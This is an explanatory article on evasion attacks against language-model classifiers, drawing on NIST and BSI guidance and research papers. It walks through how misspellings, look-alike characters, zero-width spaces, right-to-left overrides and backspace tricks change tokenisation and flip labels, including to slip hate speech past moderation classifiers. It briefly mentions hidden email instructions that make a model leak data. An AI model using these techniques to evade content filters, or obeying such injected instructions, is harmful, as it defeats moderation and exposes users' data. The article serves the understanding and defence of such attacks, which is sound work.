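# Evasion attacks on language models by small text changes, and how the term differs from "adversarial attack"

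## What a language model reads and what an attacker changes

A large language model is a program that takes text as input and outputs either more text or a label for the input. The output can depend on details that a human reader passes over, such as two swapped letters, a digit in place of a letter, or a rare word in place of a common one. An evasion attack is a deliberate change to the input of an already trained model, intended to change its output. The smallest of these changes don't affect how people read the text.

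Such attacks matter most where a model filters what writers can show an audience. If a website uses a language model to catch hate speech, people who write hate speech have a reason to look for spellings that the model misses but readers still recognize. Similar changes can also cause errors in a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Film reviews make a convenient example because the stakes are low.

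### From text to answer

A language model processes text as tokens, pieces that it handles as single units, rather than as letters. A separate program, the tokeniser, first cuts the text into these tokens. It might cut the review "A dull film with a terrible ending." into eight tokens, one for each of the seven words and one for the full stop. The tokeniser often splits longer or rarer words into several tokens. Every token has a number in the model's vocabulary, the fixed list of all the tokens the model can process.

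The model uses that number to look up the token's embedding, a list of often thousands of numbers that represents the token in all further computation. Tokens that occurred in similar surroundings during training tend to have similar embeddings, so a model can treat "terrible" and "awful" as near equivalents. After the lookup, the model no longer uses the spelling. The layers of the network process the word "terrible" by combining its embedding, step by step, with the embeddings of the tokens around it.

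What happens at the end depends on the job. A model that writes text computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. A classifier computes one score for each label instead. With two labels, the usual formula for the probability of "negative" is

P(negative) = 1 / (1 + e^−d),

where d is the score for "negative" minus the score for "positive". If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half, and the further d rises above zero, the closer the probability comes to one.

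The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) bases its classification of attacks on this difference. Its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) separates predictive AI, which classifies or predicts, from generative AI, which produces content. The distinction depends more on how a model is used than on the model itself, since the report also notes that generative models can do predictive work such as sentiment analysis, which is judging whether a text is favourable. To do this, a developer can train a language model further on labelled reviews, or ask it whether a review is positive or negative and compare the probabilities of those two words as the next token.

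During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit the training data. A language model is typically trained twice, first on a large body of general text and then, in a step called fine-tuning, on material for a specific task. Deployment begins when people start using the model on new text. A poisoning attack damages the model itself by tampering with its training data. An evasion attacker acts after training and controls only the input text, so the parameters stay the same.

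### One altered word

Suppose that d is 2.5 for the review above, so the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 92%. (The values of d in this example are invented, but the probabilities are correctly calculated from them.) An attacker replaces the letter l in "terrible" with the digit 1, which gives "terrib1e". This word is not in the vocabulary, so the tokeniser splits it into fragments whose embeddings are much less closely related to bad films. The difference d drops to 0.4 and the probability of "negative" to 60%, so the label stays the same. The attacker then changes "dull" to "du1l", which lowers d to −0.4 and the probability to 40%, and the classifier mislabels the review as "positive".

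Each of these edits is a perturbation, a small change to an input. The result of the second edit is also an adversarial example, which the glossary of Vassilev and colleagues defines as a modified input "that induces misclassification or misbehavior" of a model in use. The review with only "terrib1e" is not an adversarial example, because the classifier still got the answer right, though with less confidence. That drop in confidence still helps the attacker by showing which word is worth altering.

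An adversarial example must not change the correct answer. Replacing "terrible" with "superb" may also flip the label, but it reverses the opinion of the ending expressed in the review, so the new label may be correct. An attacker can meet this condition fairly easily with photographs by shifting the colour of each pixel by an amount too small to see. Text does not allow such fine adjustment because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, it is discrete (there is nothing halfway between "l" and "1"). They also note that adversarial examples in text have to respect its meaning. "Small" therefore has no single measure for text. Swapping a letter changes the spelling slightly and using a synonym changes the meaning slightly, but either can change the tokens substantially.

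How the attacker finds the right edit depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully and can use its parameters to calculate how each token contributes to the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond the model's answers to queries. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have, and justify studying white-box attacks as a test against the worst case. They call everything in between gray-box. Their use of "white-box" varies a little. Their general definition includes access to the training data, but their section on white-box evasion requires only the model's architecture and parameters. Someone who downloads an openly published model usually has the architecture and parameters but not the training data.

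Black-box attackers also differ in how much of the model's output they can see. If the film-review service reports its confidence, an attacker who sees it fall from 92% to 60% after one edit knows to continue. If the service returns only the label, the attacker sees "negative" before and after the edit and learns much less.

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as its attack success rate, the share of attempted inputs on which it achieves its stated goal. NIST's glossary has no entry for the term, so readers have to check what each study counted. For example, if a classifier correctly labels 180 of 200 negative reviews and an attack then flips 120 of those 180, the success rate is 67%, and accuracy falls from 90% to 30%. Including the 20 reviews that the classifier already got wrong would change the success rate to 140 out of 200, or 70%. The rate also depends on the attacker's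 goal. With two labels, there is only one wrong answer to aim for. On a scale of one to five stars, getting a one-star review rated as exactly five is harder than getting it any wrong rating, so the two goals give different rates for the same model. A rate also means little without the number of edits allowed, since anybody can fool a classifier by rewriting the whole review.

### BSI's list of changes

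Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has published a compact catalogue of the changes an attacker can make. In version 1.1 of the office's guide for companies and authorities, dated April 2024, Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Models*, name spelling errors, characters that look alike (their example is "$" for "S"), rare synonyms, words or tokens that are not in the model's vocabulary, and sentences or parts of sentences that the attacker rephrases, rearranges or inserts. Applied to the review, the list looks like this:

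| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Spelling error | A dull film with a **terribel** ending. |
| Look-alike character | A dull film with a **terrib1e** ending. |
| Rare synonym | A dull film with an **execrable** ending. |
| Word with no token of its own | A dull film with a **terriblesque** ending. |
| Rephrased sentence | The film is dull and it ends terribly. |
| Rearranged parts | With a terrible ending, a dull film. |
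| Inserted sentence | A dull film with a terrible ending. **I saw it on a Tuesday.** |

The list covers possible changes and gives no figures for how often each one works. A given model may handle half of them without trouble; a misspelling as common as "terribel" probably occurred in its training data. In one entry, BSI refers to tokens that are not in the vocabulary, but a token is by definition part of the vocabulary. A string can lack a token of its own, which is a separate weakness from having a token that the model learned little about because it hardly occurred in training.

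The listed changes also differ in size. A reader may not notice a look-alike character at all, while a synonym is visible but doesn't look suspicious. An inserted sentence can be as long as the attacker likes, so it isn't always a small change. When Alt and colleagues revised the guide for version 2.0 in January 2025, they added a smaller change, extra spaces, and two larger ones, strings of nonsense characters and prompts whose meaning the attacker has changed completely. They also wrote that attackers can refine such changes step by step until the model responds as desired.

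According to BSI, an evasion attack can aim to manipulate the model's response or to get around a protection mechanism. The result may be a malfunction that the developer did not foresee or a particular output that the attacker wanted. In the film-review example, only the response changes, because there is no protection mechanism. In the guide's own example, the attack has both effects. Under risk R23, "Manipulation through Perturbation", Alt and colleagues describe a language model that classifies hate speech and discriminatory content on social media. An author changes a few characters in a post and the model misclassifies it, as in the film-review example. But here the classifier is the protection mechanism, so the misclassified post goes through.

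### Accident and intent

This can all happen without an attacker. The same guide has an entry R6, "Incorrect Response to Specific Inputs", in its chapter on the risks of proper use. According to the entry, language models are highly sensitive to changes in input and often fail on texts that differ from their training data. Such texts can arise by accident, through many spelling mistakes, technical vocabulary, foreign words or a language the model does not know. For texts made this way on purpose, R6 refers the reader to the section on evasion attacks.

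A reviewer who types "terribel" in a hurry and an attacker who types it after an hour of trials send the classifier the same string, so they get the same answer. Only the second case is an attack, because of the intent behind it, which the text doesn't show. BSI defines an attacker as someone who acts "deliberately and intentionally", and NIST's report likewise excludes failures that occur without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. An operator often can't tell from a single misclassified review whether it was a typo or an attack.

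Intent still makes a practical difference, because an attacker can try many edits and choose one that works. If one random edit in a hundred flips the label of a certain review, a careless typist who makes one slip has a 1% chance of flipping it. An attacker who can test a hundred different edits, each with the same independent chance, finds at least one that works with a probability of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The real chances are not independent, so the figure is only a rough indication, but it shows why good results on ordinary typing errors are weak evidence of resistance to attack. It also explains why a cap on the number of prompts can hinder an attacker without reducing the typist's risk. Consistent with this, the tables in version 2.0 of the BSI guide by Alt and colleagues recommend checking and cleaning inputs against both accidental and deliberate changes, but list restrictions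 on access to the model, which can include such a cap, only against deliberate ones.

### A definition with disputed limits

The altered film review is an evasion attack by any of the current definitions, but BSI and NIST disagree about whether the term covers hidden instructions. BSI's *Security of AI-Systems* (2022) describes evasion attacks as "specifically crafted inputs that shift the model's output", which sets no limit on the size of the change or the kind of output. The 2024 guide includes prompt injections, which are inputs that make a model depart from its instructions. A later BSI guide also uses the term this broadly, and The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* describes that guide's subject as malicious instructions hidden in websites, emails or code files. NIST's index of attacks lists evasion only under predictive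 AI and has a separate entry for such hidden instructions, indirect prompt injection. An email that tells a model to leak data is therefore an evasion attack under BSI's definition but an indirect prompt injection under NIST's.

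## How tokenisation turns a small edit into a different input

Replacing the l in "terrible" with the digit 1 changes one character out of eight. But the film-review classifier works on tokens, and its input no longer contains the token for "terrible". What replaces that token depends on the tokeniser, because tokenisers have different rules for splitting a string that is not in their vocabulary.

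### Byte-pair encoding by hand

Most current language models use a tokeniser that works by byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Broken Tokens?*. An algorithm splits a training text into bytes, the units in which computers store text (an English letter or a digit takes up one byte). These bytes are the first tokens. The algorithm counts how often each pair of tokens occurs side by side, joins the most frequent pair into a new token and adds that token to the vocabulary. It repeats this, treating each new token as a unit, until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. The result is an ordered list of merges. To tokenise new text, the tokeniser splits it into bytes and applies the merges in the same order. Merges don't cross spaces, so a given word between two spaces always yields the same tokens.

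Here is an example small enough to work through on paper. The training text contains only three words: "terrible" five times, "table" four times and "terrific" three times. The pair b–l occurs nine times, five in "terrible" and four in "table", and so does l–e. The pairs t–e, e–r, r–r and r–i occur eight times each, in "terrible" and "terrific". No other pair occurs more than five times. If two pairs tie, the algorithm in this example joins the one further to the left in the word. It then learns seven merges:

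| Merge | Pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b + l | 9 | bl |
| 2 | bl + e | 9 | ble |
| 3 | t + e | 8 | te |
| 4 | te + r | 8 | ter |
| 5 | ter + r | 8 | terr |
| 6 | terr + i | 8 | terri |
| 7 | terri + ble | 5 | terrible |

With this list, the tokeniser turns "terrible" into a single token. The altered word "terrib1e" starts out as t, e, r, r, i, b, 1 and e. Merge 1 doesn't apply because b is followed by the digit 1 instead of the letter l. Merge 2 doesn't apply because it requires the token "bl", which merge 1 would have produced. Merges 3 to 6 build "terri" as before. Merge 7 doesn't apply because "terri" is followed by "b" instead of "ble". The tokeniser therefore outputs four tokens: "terri", "b", "1" and "e".

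Other strings come out of the same seven merges like this:

| Input | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| terrible | terrible | 1 |
| terribly | terri · bl · y | 3 |
| terible | ter · i · ble | 3 |
| terribel | terri · b · e · l | 4 |
| terrib1e | terri · b · 1 · e | 4 |
| t3rrible | t · 3 · r · r · i · ble | 6 |

How much an edit splits a word depends on where the edit falls. Replacing the first "e" with "3" blocks merge 3, and merges 4 to 6 all build on merge 3, so most of the word remains in single characters. A correctly spelled word can also be split, as "terribly" is here because it did not occur in the training text.

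Real vocabularies are much larger. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 existing tokenisers, most of which have between 32,000 and about 256,000 tokens. Vocabularies of this size contain common words whole, and they can also contain common mistakes. A tokeniser trained on web pages with many instances of "teh" may well have a single token for it, in which case the model receives the typo as one familiar unit.

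Many of these tokenisers also separate digits from letters before they apply any merges. They first split "terrib1e" into "terrib", "1" and "e", so no token can span the digit. The misspelling "terribel" remains one run of letters, and a large vocabulary might contain long pieces of it. Both strings yield four tokens in the toy example, but in practice a digit can break up a word more reliably than two swapped letters.

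### Longest match and highest probability

WordPiece, the tokeniser of the BERT family of language models, also builds its vocabulary by merging, but it cuts new text by longest match. It takes the longest string in the vocabulary that matches the start of a word, then does the same with the remainder until it reaches the end. If nothing matches at some point, the whole word becomes a special "unknown" token. Even if the toy vocabulary also contains "rib", the longest match at the start of "terrib1e" is "terri". WordPiece then has to cut the remaining "b1e" into single characters, which in this case gives the same four tokens as BPE.

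A unigram tokeniser starts with a very large vocabulary and removes the tokens that it can best do without. It stores a probability for every token it keeps, and it cuts a word in the way that gives the highest product of these probabilities. There are two ways to cut "terrib" into two tokens from the extended toy vocabulary. With invented probabilities, they compare as follows:

P(terri) × P(b) = 0.00002 × 0.002 = 0.00000004

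P(ter) × P(rib) = 0.0003 × 0.0004 = 0.00000012

The remaining "1" and "e" multiply both products by the same amount, so they don't affect the comparison. Cutting "terrib" into more than two tokens usually gives a lower product, because each extra token adds another small factor. The unigram tokeniser therefore outputs "ter", "rib", "1" and "e". The model receives "rib", which is also the word for a body part, where the other two tokenisers would have supplied most of the original word.

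The choice of rule can determine whether the original word remains as a token after an edit. Altıntaş and colleagues list what their tokenisers do with "capitall", an old spelling of "capital". Most produce "capit" and "all", but the WordPiece tokeniser of mBERT, a multilingual BERT model, produces "capital" and "l". So does the unigram tokeniser of XGLM, another multilingual model. WordPiece takes the longest match, so it must keep "capital" if the word is in the vocabulary and no longer entry fits. BPE doesn't guarantee this. It probably gives a different result because "all" is so common that its merges come early in the list and use up the final letters before "capital" can form. Similarly, most of the tokenisers cut "Japane" into "Jap" and "ane", while mBERT's and XGLM's keep "Japan".

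Longest-match tokenisation protects less against edits near the start of a word. The typo "doctro" swaps two letters near the end of "doctor", so mBERT's tokeniser still matches "doc" at the start, whereas it would match nothing useful at the start of "dcotor".

### From fragments back to a word

Each fragment has its own embedding, which the model learned from the places where that fragment occurred as a separate token. These can differ greatly from the places where the same letters occurred. In the toy training text, "terrible" always becomes one token, so the token "terri" appears only in "terrific". A classifier trained on reviews with this tokeniser would therefore encounter "terri" only in praise, and the misspelling "terrib1e" would count as evidence of a good film. Real cases are seldom this neat, because large vocabularies also contain "terrific" as a whole token and their fragments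 tend to come from many different words. The tokens "b", "1" and "e" don't help the classifier either, since they also occur in lists, formulas and codes unrelated to films.

To still get the right answer, the later layers have to reconstruct the word from its pieces. They can do this through attention, the operation that combines information from different positions in the text. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this reconstruction in models given text as single characters. They decoded the hidden states, the lists of numbers that the layers compute at each position, and found that these came to represent the whole-word tokens the model would normally have received. When they blocked attention between characters of the same word in the early layers, both word recovery and task performance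 dropped substantially, which is good evidence that the models depend on this process.

That experiment used only correctly spelled words, though, so it doesn't show how well the model can put together a word like "terrib1e", where one of the pieces is wrong.

### Cutting unchanged text differently

If misspelling a word did harm only because the familiar token is lost, cutting the correctly spelled word into fragments should do as much harm. Researchers can test this because a vocabulary usually allows many ways to cut the same string. The toy vocabulary from the seven merges allows 16 for "terrible": the whole word, or any of five ways to cut "terri" combined with any of three ways to cut "ble". The tokeniser produces one of these, the canonical tokenisation, and the other 15 are non-canonical. To give a model a non-canonical tokenisation, a researcher bypasses the tokeniser and feeds in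 the token numbers directly, which somebody who can only type text into a website cannot do.

Zheng and colleagues tested three models on 20 benchmarks (standard test sets). Each model had seven or eight billion parameters and had been trained to follow instructions. They compared the models' results on random non-canonical tokenisations with those on the canonical tokenisation. One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of primary-school arithmetic word problems.

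| Model | Performance kept, average of 20 benchmarks | GSM8K accuracy, canonical | GSM8K accuracy, re-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 87.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 82.0% | 70.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 73.9% | 50.8% |

These losses are small given that random re-cutting can affect every word in the prompt, whereas a single typo disturbs one. Zheng and colleagues also varied how finely they cut the text, by making the BPE tokeniser skip a random share of its merges, and found that performance generally fell as the pieces became smaller. It fell further when every character was a separate token. If fragmentation is the only problem, a model that handles a whole prompt in fragments should usually handle one fragmented word.

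A classifier might be more vulnerable than these averages suggest. All three models kept more of their performance when they could write out an answer than when they had to name an option immediately. Zheng and colleagues suspect that writing helps because the model produces normal tokens, so the later part of its answer follows familiar text. A film-review classifier returns a label immediately, so it gets no such help. None of the 20 benchmarks tested sentiment analysis, so the idea that a classifier is more vulnerable remains a guess.

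An unusual tokenisation can even improve a model's accuracy. The Llama tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 8492079913 into 849, 207, 991 and 3. Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right instead, which gives 8, 492, 079 and 913, as in the usual written form 8,492,079,913. On 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers, the model's accuracy rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Whether a non-canonical tokenisation does harm therefore depends on which tokens the model gets and what it can do with them.

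The same study also found that language models can treat oddly cut text as if it were misspelled. When given oddly cut but correctly spelled prompts, models trained only to continue text produced words such as "haviin", as though the prompts were full of typing errors. Models also trained to follow instructions gave fluent answers, and most of this improvement came from fine-tuning on example instructions and responses.

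### Re-cut text against typing errors

*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) compares the two kinds of disturbance directly. Its main comparison uses OLMo-2 7B Instruct and HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. Each task supplies the opening of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and its solution counts as correct only if it passes automatic tests.

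For the re-cut prompts, Jain and colleagues selected each token with a fixed probability and replaced it with a random valid segmentation, which left the text unchanged. For the misspelled prompts, they selected tokens at comparable rates and either doubled one letter or replaced it with its neighbour on the keyboard, and the tokeniser cut the result as usual. They repeated this many times for each task, at rates from 20% to 100% of the tokens. The model always output the most probable next token, so any variation in its answers came from changes to the prompt.

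They measured how often at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c out of n variants of a task lead to a correct program, the chance that a random selection of k variants includes at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a single attempt this reduces to c/n, the ordinary success rate.

At every value of k, the model solved fewer tasks with the re-cut prompts than with the misspelled ones. It did best with unaltered prompts. For those, the researchers got different attempts by having the model choose randomly among probable next tokens. They plot the results as curves and don't give a number for the gap. The ranking was broadly the same on GSM8K and on a version of it in which the model answers in Python code.

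Fragmentation alone did more damage than misspelling, even though a misspelling also changes the letters. This seems to support the tokenisation account very strongly, but the comparison has several weaknesses. One is that, in the programming tasks, the typos affected only the description, while the re-cutting also affected the surrounding code. That can't fully explain the difference, because a plain GSM8K prompt contains no code and the ranking there was similar.

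A more serious problem is that the comparison does not control for how much each change fragments the text. A typo in "terrible" often leaves a large piece such as "terri" intact, while a random segmentation tends to break the word into smaller pieces. Of the 15 non-canonical ways to cut "terrible" with the toy vocabulary, nine produce more tokens than the typo "terrib1e" does. In the study, too, the re-cut prompts had more tokens than the misspelled ones, and the model solved more tasks when the researchers re-cut only a moderate share of the tokens. At equal rates, the re-cut prompts were therefore probably more fragmented, and the model might have done worse on the typos if fragmentation had been equal.

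The effect of re-cutting also depends on the model. OLMo-2 was by far the most sensitive of the three models Zheng and colleagues tested. Jain and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B did almost as well on re-cut HumanEval prompts as on normal ones, but they didn't report a comparison with typos for that model. If re-cutting barely affects a model, fragmentation can't explain much of the harm a typo does to it.

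They also looked inside OLMo-2 to see how far the disturbance spreads. For a selection of HumanEval prompts, they took the hidden state at the final token and calculated its displacement,

x = h′ − h,

where h belongs to the normal prompt and h′ to the altered one. If the model treated both prompts as identical, x would be zero. Over the course of training, the average displacement shrank in the early and middle layers for re-cut and misspelled prompts alike, but it never vanished, and in the last layer it grew. (The last layer differs from the one before it only by a rescaling step, so some of that growth may be a matter of scale.) The model had thus learned to bring the different versions closer together and still carried a difference through to its output.

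Another experiment shows how much of a re-cut text the model can use. Jain and colleagues gave OLMo-2 re-cut passages from Wikipedia, then had it predict the same passages. They measured its surprisal, which is −log P for a token to which the model gave the probability P. The average was about 2.5 nats per token (the unit for natural logarithms) without the re-cut copy and about 0.06 with it. These averages correspond to typical probabilities of 8% and 94% for the correct next token. The prompt included a statement that the two texts were identical, which made the task easier, but this hint could only help if the model could recover the text from the fragments.

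### Fourteen models that differ in their tokeniser

Another way to isolate the effect is to leave the edit alone and change the tokeniser. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models, each with a different tokeniser, with the same architecture, initial parameters and collection of training texts. Each has about a billion parameters, not counting the embeddings. They tested the models on simple multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France or the number of days in a week, in five languages. Native speakers had then altered the questions in ways that occur in practice. The result for each model is its relative drop in accuracy,

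(A − A′) / A,

where A is the accuracy on the original questions and A′ the accuracy on the altered ones. A model that falls from 90% to 72% has a drop of 0.20.

One group of alterations, which the study calls noise, includes typos, neighbouring keys pressed by mistake, missing letters or spaces, and text-recognition errors such as 0 for O. In English, the average drop for noise was 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.19 across the 14 models. In the other four languages, the average was 0.21.

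Altıntaş and colleagues observe that tokenisers which keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to noise. According to them, one wrong character breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, while a tokeniser that uses small pieces anyway cuts the damaged word in much the same way as the intact one. This fits the mechanism in the toy example, but their detailed results for English only partly agree with it. These are the figures for eight of the tokenisers:

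| Tokeniser | Method | "doctro" becomes | Drop, English typos | Drop, all English noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | single bytes | d · o · c · t · r · o | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| mBERT | WordPiece | doc · tro | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Comma | BPE | doc · tro | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2 | BPE | do · ct · ro | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 | BPE | doct · ro | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Tekken | BPE | doct · ro | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Aya | BPE | doct · ro | 0.10 | 0.19 |
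| GPT-4o | BPE | doct · ro | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The mBERT tokeniser leaves about 90% of English words whole, and its model's performance dropped more than average under noise overall. With typos alone, however, it dropped less than that of the model that works on single bytes. The tokenisers of Aya and GPT-4o split "doctro" identically, yet the models' drops for typos in general are 0.10 and 0.24 respectively. One example can't represent a whole category of typos, and the English tests started from only a few dozen original questions, so differences in a single column may be partly due to chance. But Altıntaş and colleagues report that the share of words a tokeniser splits does not explain the differences in robustness across their benchmark. It is plausible that whole-word tokenisers tend to be more vulnerable, but nobody has yet tested this separately.

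TokenMonster had the smallest average drop across all kinds of alteration, at 0.17 compared with 0.24 for the 14 models together. It has only 32,000 tokens, all from English text, and it looks ahead before splitting the text. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that it is robust because it handles variants of a word consistently. Many tokenisers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front, but TokenMonster treats them as one. Its model was also the weakest on the original questions, at 76% accuracy compared with 84% on average, so its robustness may involve a trade-off with accuracy.

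Even this design can't fully separate the effects of a tokeniser's features, because the 14 tokenisers differ in vocabulary size, method, treatment of digits and training text. The amount of text used to train the models also differed. Each model processed the same number of tokens, which came to 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-based model and up to 477 gigabytes for the others. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four of the models on equal amounts of text and got similar drops, so this difference probably doesn't explain much.

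### What tokenisation leaves unexplained

None of these studies measures how large a part tokenisation plays. The best indication that other causes exist comes from the byte-based model, which has no word tokens for a typo to break up. If broken tokens were the only problem, small edits should barely affect this model. Its performance dropped less than average on ordinary English spelling mistakes (0.06 against 0.14), but by almost the average amount on English noise as a whole (0.14 against 0.15).

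Some of the remaining harm comes from the changed letters themselves, which can spell a different word. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", six of the 14 models got the answer wrong. Most tokenisers have a whole token for each of these words, so the edit doesn't split the word into smaller tokens. The model receives a familiar token with the wrong meaning and has to infer the intended word from context.

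How well a model does this depends heavily on its training. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokeniser's design matters more for robustness than the model's size or length of training, which is a reasonable reading of their results across all the alterations they tested. Their results for noise in English, the alteration closest to the edits in the film review, suggest otherwise. When they trained models of three sizes with the Llama-3.2 tokeniser, the drop was 0.20 at 300 million parameters, 0.15 at one billion and 0.09 at seven billion. They also tested Google's Gemma-2-2B, which was trained on about 20 times as many tokens as their models. Its drop was 0.02, compared with 0.16 for their own model with the Gemma-2 tokeniser. The two models differ in more than the amount of training, but the tokeniser splits words in the same places for both.

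The questions were easy and the errors were of kinds that occur by accident, so the small drops are weak evidence that the models would resist a deliberate attack. Altıntaş and colleagues also did not test any of the largest commercial models.

Even when the model fails to recover a word, the label changes only if that word was decisive. In the film-review example, the two edits lowered d, the lead of "negative" over "positive", by 2.9 in total. If the reviewer had also complained about the acting and the music, and d had started at 5 instead of 2.5, the same edits would have lowered it to 2.1. The tokeniser would have split "terrible" and "dull" into the same pieces, but the classifier would still have given "negative" a probability of 89%.

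## Misspellings, look-alike characters and invisible characters

An attacker can break up a word such as "terrible" with an obvious misspelling or an invisible change. Both kinds of edit alter characters but not the choice of words. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021) describes two well-known attack programs that mostly make visible changes. DeepWordBug swaps, substitutes, deletes or inserts single letters. TextBugger also puts spaces inside words and replaces letters with similar-looking ones.

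Other studies imitate typing errors by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. Which errors are realistic depends on how people type. Japanese writers usually type the sound of a word and let a program convert it into characters, so an error can produce a correctly spelled but wrong word. Most research on typing errors focuses on English and rarely covers such cases, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026).

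### What the reader sees and what the model receives

A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but has a different code. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" are a common example. Unicode, the standard that numbers characters across the world's scripts, lists them as U+0061 and U+0430 in hexadecimal (base 16). Computers usually store these numbers in UTF-8, which uses one byte for numbers up to 127, so the Latin "a" is the byte 61. The Cyrillic "а" has the number 1,072, or 10000110000 in binary, and needs two bytes. UTF-8 splits the eleven binary digits into 10000 and 110000 and adds the prefixes 110 and 10, which gives 11010000 and 10110000, or D0 and B0 in hexadecimal.

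| Character | Unicode number | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Latin a | U+0061 | 61 |
| Cyrillic а | U+0430 | D0 B0 |
| Latin e | U+0065 | 65 |
| Cyrillic е | U+0435 | D0 B5 |
| Zero-width space | U+200B | E2 80 8B |
| Right-to-left override | U+202E | E2 80 AE |
| Backspace | U+0008 | 08 |

The last three characters have no visible shape. A zero-width space marks a place where a line may break. The right-to-left override, which exists for scripts such as Arabic and Hebrew, makes a program display the following characters from right to left. A backspace can make a program hide the character before it, but that character stays in the stored text.

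The toy tokeniser, whose seven merges turn "terrible" into a single token, shows what a model receives after each kind of edit. Each byte that no merge covers stays a separate token.

| Edit | What the reader sees | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted letter | terrrible | terr · r · i · ble |
| Deleted letter | terrble | terr · ble |
| Swapped letters | terrilbe | terri · l · b · e |
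| Neighbouring key | terrivle | terri · v · l · e |
| Symbol for a letter | terr!ble | terr · ! · ble |
| Homoglyph (Cyrillic е at the end) | terriblе | terri · bl · D0 · B5 |
| Zero-width space after "terri" | terrible | terri · E2 · 80 · 8B · ble |
| "x" and a backspace after "terri" | terrible | terri · x · 08 · ble |
| Letters stored backwards between two control characters | terrible | E2 · 80 · AE · e · l · b · i · r · r · e · t · E2 · 80 · AC |

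The symbol edit is the same type as BSI's "$" for "S": readers notice it but can still read the word easily. The last four edits leave the word looking normal in most programs. How noticeable an edit is is a poor guide to how much it changes the tokens. The missing letter is easy to spot and leaves two large tokens, while the backwards spelling is invisible and leaves 14 tokens, none longer than a byte.

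Real tokenisers differ from this one in the details. A vocabulary built from multilingual text probably has a single token for the Cyrillic "е", which the model learned mainly from Russian or Ukrainian words. A tokeniser that doesn't work from bytes may output only its "unknown" token for a rare character.

### "Bad Characters"

Criminals used invisible characters before machine-learning researchers studied them. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a phishing method that Avanan's security team discovered in late 2018. Attackers put zero-width characters inside malicious links, which kept Microsoft's Office 365 from detecting the links. The paper lists 24 suitable characters and claims to be the first to explore their effect on machine learning. Homoglyphs had also appeared in spam and phishing long before *Attacking Neural Text Detectors* (Wolff and Wolff, 2020) used them against programs that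 detect machine-written text.

The broadest early study, *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, June 2021), sorted edits that don't change how a text looks into four classes: invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions. A "deletion" here means a character followed by a backspace, as in the table, not a missing letter. The study tested all four classes on five open-source models and three commercial services, with up to five edits per text. An automatic search chose the edits using only the systems' outputs.

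| Task | System | Strongest reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | IBM's open-source classifier | Performance fell by up to 75% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | A RoBERTa model published by Facebook | Attacker's chosen label in up to 80.0% of attempts |
| Finding names in a text | A BERT model | Attacker's chosen label in up to 90.2% of attempts |
| Naming the emotion in a text | A DistilBERT model | Attacker's chosen label in up to 79.2% of attempts |

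The other four systems were Facebook's English–French translation model, Google Translate, Microsoft's translation service and Google's Perspective API, which rates comments for toxicity. All four did worse as the number of edits grew. Some edited sentences that the search found for one commercial translator also worked against the other.

The success rates in the table overstate the effect of the edits. In the sentence-comparison task, Boucher and colleagues targeted each of the three labels in turn, including the correct one, so about 33% of attempts would succeed without any edit. In the name-finding task, they counted an attempt as successful if at least one output token had the chosen label. Still, five invisible edits raised the success rate in the sentence-comparison task from about 33% to 80%, which is a large effect, and one edit was enough to reduce accuracy considerably.

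Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's classifier, the name finder or the emotion classifier. Boucher and colleagues suspect that these models' tokenisers discard such characters or that the characters occurred in the training data. The first explanation also fits the success of the other classes of attack, because a tokeniser that discards control characters would drop the backspace but keep the "x" before it, and would leave reversed letters in their stored order.

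An invisible edit is only useful if it reaches the model intact. How convincing a homoglyph looks depends on the font, and most programs don't copy deleted text to the clipboard, so someone who copies a passage from the screen usually leaves the hidden letters behind. Text messages carry these edits more reliably. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that invisible characters and homoglyphs survived delivery over SMS and its successor RCS, and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

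Other papers applied the four classes in new areas. *Boosting Big Brother*, by Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, used unusual encodings to control which results Google, Bing and an open-source search engine returned for particular queries. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) applied the method to a BERT classifier that checks claims against evidence, and its automatic search often chose names and main verbs to alter. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) adapted the classes to test how well GPT models understand program code.

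### Where the effect of homoglyphs levels off

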